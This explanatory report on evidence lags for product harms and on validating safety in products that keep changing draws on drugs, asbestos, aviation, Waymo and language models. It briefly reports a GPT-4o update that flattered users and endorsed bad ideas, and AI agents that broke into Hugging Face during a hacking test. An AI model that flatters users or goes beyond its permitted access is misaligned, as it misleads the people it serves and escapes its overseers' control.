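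Part of the ten-million-fold figure comes from running more copies of AI models, but much of it comes from making the models more efficient and capable, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as equivalent to adding researchers. They also compare a 25-fold yearly rise (2,400%) in AI research effort with a 4% rise in human research effort, and estimate that AI effort is growing 600 times as fast. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort is growing about 82 times as fast.

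Many economists think bottlenecks would prevent such a speed-up. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Suppose a research project is 70% thinking and 30% laboratory work, and AI makes the thinking 10,000 times faster. If the laboratory work has to wait for the thinking and takes as long as before, the project goes only about 3.3 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. With the same shares, their formula gives about 630 times as much research effort (10,000^0.7) for 10,000 times as much thinking.

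Most of the disagreement is about how far thought can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, learn more from old data and use simulations, and that robots could eventually do the laboratory work. They also note that some fields could advance much faster than others. But they acknowledge that under another plausible formula, in which extra researchers eventually spend most of their time waiting for results, ten million times the effort would make progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Drug research supports the economists, since much cheaper sequencing and screening did not stop the long fall in new drugs per dollar.

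The mathematical results of 2026 show how much AI can achieve in a field with few such bottlenecks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists several. AI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage. That proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

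These results are strong evidence that AI can speed up research that consists mainly of reasoning, which is where MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the fastest progress. They are much weaker evidence that it can speed up medicine or materials science. A computer can check a formal proof without laboratory work. Genewein and colleagues' list also includes AI systems that suggest new uses for existing drugs, but doctors still have to test those suggestions on patients, and getting the idea from AI does not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

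## How long harms took to come to light

Medicines go through years of trials before going on sale, but regulators still learn about many of their dangers afterwards. About a third of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety problem serious enough for the agency to act on, typically about four years after approval. For asbestos and leaded petrol, good evidence of harm took more than 50 years to emerge. Some harms from AI have come to light within days, but slower ones could take years to appear, while the models change every few months.

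### Why evidence comes late

A rare harm may not show up until a great many people have used a product. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them has liver failure. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the risk of a harm that none of n users suffered. This is called the rule of three. The trial therefore rules out a risk much above 1 in 1,000, but not a smaller one. If ten million people then took the drug, as many as 10,000 could have liver failure without contradicting the trial.

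The rule works only if doctors would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harms and how long they followed the patients.

When a drug raises the risk of a common illness, the harm can be harder to spot than when it causes a rare one. Suppose 1% of older patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises that to 1.3%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group, about 20 patients on the drug and 15 on a placebo would have heart attacks, a difference that could easily be chance. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack would have no particular reason to suspect the drug.

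An unusual disease is much easier to trace to its cause than a common one. In South Africa in the 1950s, two doctors studied 47 cases of mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer, and found earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two. Lung cancer was harder to link to asbestos because so many people also got it from smoking.

Some harms take years to appear, however many people are exposed. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes a 1930 British study of 363 asbestos workers. The study found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more and in none of those employed for less than four years, so a study of new workers alone would have missed the disease. The 66% was probably too low, because the researchers examined only people still at work and missed those who had left through illness.

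Finally, someone has to collect the data. Most countries rely on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, but more than 90% of the serious ones go unreported, according to an estimate cited in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

### What happens after a drug is approved

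The best measurements of how long harms take to come to light are from medicine. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, following them until February 2017. It found 123 safety events, which affected 71 of the drugs (32%). Only three were withdrawals for safety reasons, and the rest were new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) or FDA safety communications.

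For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and half of the first events came between 2.5 and 6 years. The true median is probably a little longer, since problems with a drug approved in late 2010 had only about six years to appear. Events were about twice as common among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit.

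More recent figures for cancer drugs look worse, but they use a broader definition. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the warnings on a label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count.

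Among prescription drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn for safety reasons, the median time from launch was four years to the first published report of the harm and ten years to the first withdrawal. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reports these figures from a search for every prescription drug that a company or regulator had withdrawn for safety reasons since 1950.

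Harms were first reported sooner after launch for newer drugs. Part of this trend comes from the search ending in 2014, because a drug launched in 2004 could be included only if its harm was reported within ten years. Quicker reporting also didn't lead to faster action. In 71% of cases, the best available evidence was only a set of reports about individual patients, so some of those drugs may have been safer than they seemed. 39% of the 462 drugs were withdrawn in only one country.

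### Rofecoxib

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in May 1999. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The first strong warning came after about a year, in June 2000, when the FDA received the results of a large trial. In that trial, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that warnings about heart risks appeared on the label only in April 2002. The decisive trial, in 2004, compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could no longer explain the difference.

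*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined the trials in the order they finished. Those finished by the end of 2000 included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk of heart attack was 2.3 times as high on rofecoxib as on other treatments (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Naproxen, one of those treatments, seemed to cut heart attacks by only about 14%, far too little to explain the gap. The evidence lag was therefore about a year and a half, and the drug stayed on the market for nearly four more years.

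Health records might have revealed rofecoxib's harm at about the same time. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records to find 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They detected a raised risk with two years of data when they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's earlier use. They needed three years of data when they instead compared these patients with similar rofecoxib users who had stayed well.

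The two-year result deserves some caution because the first method could overstate the risk. While a drug's sales are growing, patients are more likely to be taking it in any later period, whether or not it harms them. With five years of data, the estimated increase in risk was 83% using that method and 18% using the other. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. In 1999 a safety office would have had to check hundreds of drugs against hundreds of diseases, and many of the apparent links would have been false alarms.

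Another study, *The Tell-Tale Heart*, found a sharp rise in heart problems within eight months of rofecoxib's launch. But cardiologists adopted a more sensitive definition of a heart attack in 2000, which could also have raised the number of cases recorded.

### Cigarettes, asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

| Product | Mass use begins | First credible warning | Accepted proof | Years from mass use to proof |
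|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes (lung cancer) | About 1920 | 1939 | 1964 | 44 |
| Asbestos (asbestosis) | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | 51 |
| Asbestos (mesothelioma) | 1879 | 1940s–1950s | 1964 | 85 |
| Leaded petrol (children's brains) | 1925 | 1922 | 1979 | 54 |
| CFCs (ozone layer) | About 1950 | 1974 | 1988 | 38 |

Many of the dates in the table are debatable. For cigarettes, the warning is a study by the German doctor Franz Müller and the proof is the US Surgeon General's report, but large studies had already convinced many researchers in the 1950s. For asbestos, 1879 is the year large-scale mining began in Canada, and the 1898 warning came from the British factory inspector Lucy Deane. CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

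Most of the warnings come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies whose first volume covers 14 hazards. These cases can't show how long evidence of harm usually takes to emerge, because all 14 are harms that governments missed. The agency asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but judged none of the examples suitable. A credible warning is also easier to recognise once you know it was right. Other factory inspectors may have worried about dusts that turned out to be harmless.

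Leaded petrol shows how much a lack of research can delay the discovery of harm. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that the fuel would be a serious menace to public health. At a conference in 1925, a health official from Ohio said that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisonings. That was far too short to detect a poison that builds up slowly, and nobody had been testing children.

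A government committee then studied 252 people for seven months. It found no good reason to ban the fuel but warned that longer exposure might be harmful, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, and the carmaker General Motors paid for all the research on it.

The industry's chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same factory. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and harmless at such levels. Critics pointed out that everyone in the factory had been exposed. Kehoe then tested Mexican farmers and found lead in their bodies too. It took until 1965 for the geochemist Clair Patterson to show that people everywhere carried far more lead than their ancestors had.

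In 1979 Herbert Needleman, co-author of the case study, linked lead in children's milk teeth to IQ scores about five points lower. The industry attacked his work. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. National surveys described in *Lead in petrol* (1990) show the two falling closely together.

Asbestos had another problem, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Factories gradually reduced their dust, so whenever a study showed that workers had fallen ill, the owners could reply, often correctly, that the air was now less dusty. But lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma about 40, so nobody could tell whether the new conditions were safe until decades later, when conditions had changed again.

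### Social media and teenagers

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, and researchers still disagree about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. The share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, then fell to 53% in 2023. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media, which spread among teenagers at the start of that period. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that many other things changed too, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

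Researchers also dispute the size of the effect. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge object that the analysis lumps television and gaming together with social media, and boys together with girls, which could hide serious harm to girls who use social media heavily.

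Better evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened at some American colleges before others. Luca Braghieri and colleagues found in 2022 that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived at their college, by about 0.09 standard deviations on average. In another study, an experiment, researchers paid adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The adults' emotional state improved, but by even less.

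Neither result settles the question for teenagers today. The Facebook that students joined in 2004 had no endless feed of short videos. And an experiment in which one person leaves a network can't show what would happen if all their friends left too, which Haidt thinks matters most.

### Which harms AI users notice quickly

Among a billion users, a harm that affects one in a million would produce about 1,000 cases, whereas a trial of 3,000 people would almost certainly miss it. Someone still has to notice that the cases are connected before the harm comes to light.

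Obvious faults come to light almost at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the update made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer, since people rarely complain about answers they enjoy.

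Security breaches can also come to light quickly, because they leave records and have an obvious victim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. By August, METR had published an investigation that found about 700 agents had taken part.

Harm to mental health is much harder to establish. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

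These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many users in crisis. ChatGPT could make some of them worse and help others, and a count of conversations can't separate the two effects. As with heart attacks, the harm is common and has many other causes.

Experiments could show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more, but those so far have been short. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But they may have used it more because they were lonely to begin with, and no group went without it. Four weeks is also very little time for a friendship to fade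 or a habit to form.

There is some early evidence of lost skills. Researchers studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

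Researchers may also run short of non-users to compare with users. Since 62% of working-age Americans already use generative AI, people who don't are increasingly unusual, and many of them have colleagues or classmates who do. Unlike Kehoe's critics, AI companies can give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. These comparisons can show which version is worse for people, but not whether they would be better off without a chatbot.

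### Twenty-one versions later

Evidence about a drug typically takes four years to arrive. If evidence about an AI model took as long, its maker would have released about 21 newer top models by then, at the 2026 pace of one every 2.3 months. Counting only whole-number versions, which come out about every 13 months, it would have released nearly four.

| Evidence lag | Every new version | Whole numbers only |
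|---|---|---|
| 3 days (the flattering update) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 years (rofecoxib in health records) | 10 | 1.8 |
| 4 years (typical first drug warning) | 21 | 3.7 |
| 20 years (lung cancer from asbestos) | 104 | 18 |

A four-year lag is only 0.7 of a generation for the Volkswagen Golf, and zero generations for a drug whose formula stays the same. When doctors learned about rofecoxib's risks in 2004, the pill was the same one patients had taken in 1999.

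The harms of AI may change as models change. If people lose a skill because they stop practising it, a better model could make the problem worse by giving them even less reason to practise. A harm that comes from one model's behaviour, such as flattery, may disappear with the next update.

An experiment in Turkish high schools suggests that a chatbot's design can greatly affect how well students learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students a chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. In a later exam without it, these students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Other students used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and they did about as well in the exam as those without AI. The experiment ran in autumn 2023, and a journal published the results in June 2025, by which time OpenAI had released five newer top models.

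## How use makes a technology safer, and why that needs stable designs

Airliners, cars and nuclear reactors all became much safer over decades of use. Much of the improvement came from a repeated process in which people used a design, reported its failures and investigated the causes, and engineers then fixed every copy. Engineers call the resulting record "operating experience."

In 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had most likely meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times too fast. The same knob controlled both settings, and the display showed the two numbers in almost the same way. Airbus changed the display to show the descent rate in four digits. Because the other A320s worked the same way, the lesson from one crash could make the whole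 fleet safer.

### Why each improvement takes longer

Engineers often describe this kind of progress, called reliability growth, with the formula

N(t) = a × t^b

Here N(t) is the total number of failures after running time t, and a and b are constants. Failures come at a steady rate if b is 1 and become rarer if b is below 1. The failure rate at time t is a × b × t^(b − 1). James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed this pattern in the company's machines in the 1960s. It has the same mathematical form as Wright's law for costs.

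Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from the testing of a military-style command and control program, in which programmers fixed faults as they appeared:

| Total running time | Failures so far | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6,380 | 40 | 289 |
| 20,567 | 80 | 490 |
| 74,364 | 130 | 1,054 |

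Between the first and last rows, running time grew 11.7-fold and failures 3.25-fold, so b is ln 3.25 / ln 11.7, or about 0.48. With that value, the failure rate halves each time the total running time grows about 3.8-fold.

Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

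A fix can also introduce a new fault. The formula assumes that reliability improves on average, but Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually stop getting more reliable, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

### Airliners

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built passenger and cargo jets into four generations and averages each generation's accident rate over its last ten years of data.

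| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets | 2.45 | Early 1980s |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 | Around 2010 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

Many of the changes responded to particular kinds of accident. Crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground under the pilots' control fell by 87% between the second and third generations, after better navigation displays and terrain warnings arrived. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports that fatal accidents from loss of control fell by 91% between the third and fourth.

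The comparison between the first and last generations exaggerates the effect of design, because pilot training and air traffic control also improved. The third and fourth generations are easier to compare because they flew in the same years, but different airlines may fly them. Airbus also has a commercial interest, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its figures leave out that year's Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including the crash would raise the fourth generation's rate a little but not close the gap with the third.

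Aircraft design is only part of how use makes flying safer. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) lists the flight crew as the primary cause of 66% of the 1990s crashes that destroyed a jet and had a known cause, and the aircraft as the cause of 13%. Airlines therefore also learned by changing how they trained crews and how pilots spoke to each other in the cockpit.

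Airbus's safety data for each generation of airliner starts in the generation's tenth year, which leaves out the most dangerous period. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised the cabin until the metal cracked. Later manufacturers learned from the result, but by the time the Comet's makers had solved the problem, rivals such as the Boeing 707 had arrived. The A320 had three fatal crashes in its first four years, and the Boeing 737 MAX had two in its first two years.

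Modern aircraft may need a longer settling-in period. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* argues that with so much computerised design, it takes longer to learn where the theory is wrong. That claim covers faults in general, most of which don't cause accidents.

Flying is still getting safer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

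### Cars and reactors

American roads had about 24 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1921, 5.5 in 1966, 1.73 in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013. The rate fell by an average of about 3.3% a year over those 92 years, then rose to about 1.4 in 2021.

The causes of safety gains are harder to separate for cars than for aircraft. Vehicle design explains much of the recent improvement, but seat belt laws, better roads and better emergency medicine also helped. For most of the twentieth century, feedback from crashes to car design was also weak. Police recorded crashes to decide who was to blame, and the US federal government began its national database of fatal crashes only in 1975.

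The nuclear industry learned from an accident how dangerous it is not to share experience. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They realised what had happened after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to warn other operators, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

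Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects reports of failures, sends the lessons to every plant and inspects the plants itself. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the institute.

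Standardised reactors seem to help operators learn, though most of the evidence is about reliability and cost rather than safety. In 1993 Richard Lester and Mark McCabe compared reactors in France, where one company ran a few standard designs, with those in the United States, where dozens of companies ran many. They found that operators learned more from reactors of the same design, especially at the same site, which helped to explain France's better performance. Later research found that construction costs fell mainly when the same firm built the same model again.

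The drawback of a standard design is that everything built to it shares its flaws. In late 2021 the French operator EDF found cracks in the pipes of one reactor and then in others of similar design. It shut a dozen reactors for checks and repairs, and in 2022 French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in over 30 years. An AI model is an extreme case, since every copy is identical.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

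The loop lowers the failure rate, but showing that it has become low enough takes a great deal of use. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. If a car has a chance R of getting through any given mile without a fatal failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

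n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of driving a mile without a death (R) is 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence (C) that driverless cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive 275 million miles (n) without a death. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate, gives almost the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

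Real cars will have some failures, which makes the task harder:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A car only 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles of driving to show the difference.

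*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises calculations like these for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million miles another way, so the criticism doesn't affect that figure. It matters little for the billion-mile figures, because driving that far would involve dozens of deaths, enough for the normal distribution to work reasonably well. Kalra disclosed that her husband was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, but the arithmetic is easy to check and the result was inconvenient for Google.

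All these figures assume the car doesn't change. Kalra and Paddock note that developers will probably improve their cars during years of testing, and may then need more miles because the technology has changed. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death, split equally among five versions of its software. If the versions are similar enough to count as one, the company has matched the human rate, but if only the latest version's 55 million miles count, it has ruled out only rates above about 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate.

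The right answer is usually somewhere in between, but nobody knows exactly where. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers would need a way to measure how similar two programs are, and that none exists.

### The limits of testing

The problem is worse for systems that must almost never fail. American aviation guidance asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from some aircraft equipment. Littlewood and Strigini considered what someone could conclude from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, if they had no other evidence about it. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

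t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without a failure, it would already need to have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without one.

Other evidence, such as a company's record with earlier programs, gives only limited assurance. Suppose a company has used the same development method for ten programs, and all ten met the target. On similar assumptions, the chance that the next one will meet it is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is far too high for a program that flies an aircraft.

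Engineers have traditionally changed a design in small steps and used each version long enough to build up a record of how it performs. This works if they understand how the parts affect each other. But strengthening one part of a bridge can shift the strain to another, and the effects of changing a program are even harder to predict.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer systems that don't depend heavily on one program. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety than that had to have a separate backup.

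Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found it still valid. Faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, but relying on those tests meant deciding whether to trust the simulator. They also stressed that they had never claimed a single numerical limit for all software, because a program of a few lines allows a very different level of confidence from a national air traffic control system.

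### Waymo

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has built up a long safety record while changing its software many times. Waymo (2023) reported two crashes serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

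| Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

The first two rows come from Waymo's updates (Waymo; Waymo, 2026). By June, its cars had been in about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

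Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. A combined figure could hide a bad recent release, but the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% when Waymo added the latest 51 million miles. If Waymo calculated the figure the same way both times, the reduction over those miles alone must have been between about 80% and 85%, allowing for rounding.

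The total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Counting that death, regardless of who was at fault, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

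Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Human drivers as a group include drunk people and people in old cars, which makes them easier to beat. An insurance study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models over 25 million miles. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims, though some of the recent models presumably had drunk drivers too.

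Waymo checks each software release against set criteria before putting it on the road, rather than relying only on the miles driven by earlier versions. In one simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A library of past crashes like this stays useful however often the software changes, partly because each release does nearly the same job, carrying passengers through much the same streets.

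### What a new language model inherits

Language models build up operating experience much faster than cars. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous answer less than once in 100 million requests, its maker would need about 300 million requests without such an answer. In mid-2025 ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion requests a day, or 300 million about every three hours. But a chatbot's failures are harder to notice than car crashes, because the user may never find out that its medical advice was wrong.

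Developers can reuse incident records from earlier models, and the tests based on them, when they check a new model. After the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its pre-release checks. It can run those tests on any later model. Developers can also keep using the software that scans conversations for signs of misuse, and the staff who monitor for misuse already know what to look for. But old tests can become less useful if they end up in a new model's training data, because the model may then pass them without having improved in general.

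Knowledge of one model's particular failures is much less likely to carry over. In early 2023 researchers found that GPT-3 could not repeat a certain Reddit username and answered "distribute" instead. The username had its own entry in the model's tokenizer but had apparently hardly appeared in its training text. OpenAI's next tokenizer no longer had that entry, so the failure disappeared. A later tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o, contained Chinese spam phrases that caused similar problems. The specific finding was soon useless, but it remained useful to check new tokenizers for entries that rarely appear in the training text.

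Failure rates are also hard to carry over from one model to the next, because new models are often used for new tasks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one setting doesn't predict its reliability in another. Years of experience with chatbots that answer questions are little help in predicting how often an agent with access to a company's files will delete the wrong one.

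Developers also can't fix a language model the way Airbus fixed the A320's display, by changing one part and leaving the rest alone. They usually have to train the model further, which can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault. If a new model shares its predecessor's base model and has had only a little extra training, more of the evidence about the predecessor probably still applies.

The software around a model can stay the same for longer than the model itself. A company might require a person's approval before an agent deletes files, and keep that rule through ten changes of model. Engineers could then gain years of experience with the rule and its failures, much as nuclear plant operators do with separate backup systems. A new model might still remove files in a way the rule doesn't cover.

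## How regulators and developers check products that keep changing

Flu vaccines change almost every year, too often to run a large trial of each new version. Regulators approve each one as a small change to a familiar product and mainly check the change. They review many medical devices and aircraft similarly. This works when the change is small and the older product was safe. Regulators who relied on it missed serious safety problems in some hip implants and the Boeing 737 MAX.

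### Flu vaccines

Twice a year, advisers to the World Health Organization study which flu viruses are spreading and recommend strains for the next season's vaccines. In the United States, the FDA makes the final choice. Each manufacturer then applies to amend its existing licence, with data on the new virus stock and the vaccine's purity and strength. It doesn't have to run a new trial to show that the vaccine prevents flu. A new manufacturing method, or an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response, normally requires new trials.

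European regulators used to ask for a yearly trial in about 100 people, but stopped in the mid-2010s because they learned little from the results. By the rule of three, a trial that size can rule out only side effects that affect more than about 3% of people.

In 2010 the Australian company CSL changed only the virus strains in a vaccine, which it made by a process that had worked for years. By one estimate, about 1 in 110 of the young children who received it had a seizure caused by fever. Health officials stopped giving it to under-fives within weeks. CSL later found that its process hadn't broken up the new viruses as thoroughly as the old ones.

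### Devices that resemble earlier ones

Most medical devices that the FDA reviews reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k). At least 90 days before selling a device, the maker submits a comparison with an existing one, the "predicate". The FDA clears the new device if it has the same intended use as the predicate, is as safe and effective, and has no new technology that raises different safety questions. Most submissions include no trials in patients. The maker has to submit again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the maker itself first judges whether a change could do so.

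Each cleared device can become the predicate for another, so small differences add up. If every device kept 95% of its predecessor's design, the tenth successor might keep only about 60% of the original.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip replacement with a metal ball in a metal socket, in 2005. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its predicates, the earlier devices cited to support clearance, back more than five decades through 95 devices. Those devices included early metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many patients needed a second operation.

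DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. British records showed that around 13% of ASR XL patients had needed another operation within five years. In many patients, metal particles from the joint had damaged the surrounding tissue. In 2016 the FDA began requiring makers of such hips to submit full evidence of safety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker that changes a certified design applies to amend its type certificate. Under the US changed-product rule, the new version has to meet current safety standards. Older standards can still apply if the change isn't significant, for parts the change doesn't affect, or where meeting a current standard would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration, how it is built, or the assumptions behind its original approval. The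 maker proposes how to classify each change and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides, though it delegates much of the detailed checking to the maker's own staff.

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was already pointing steeply up, the engines produced extra lift that pushed it up further. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

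In Boeing's first design, MCAS needed two kinds of sensor reading before it acted, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for the second kind of reading. A single faulty sensor could then trigger MCAS repeatedly. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements did not.

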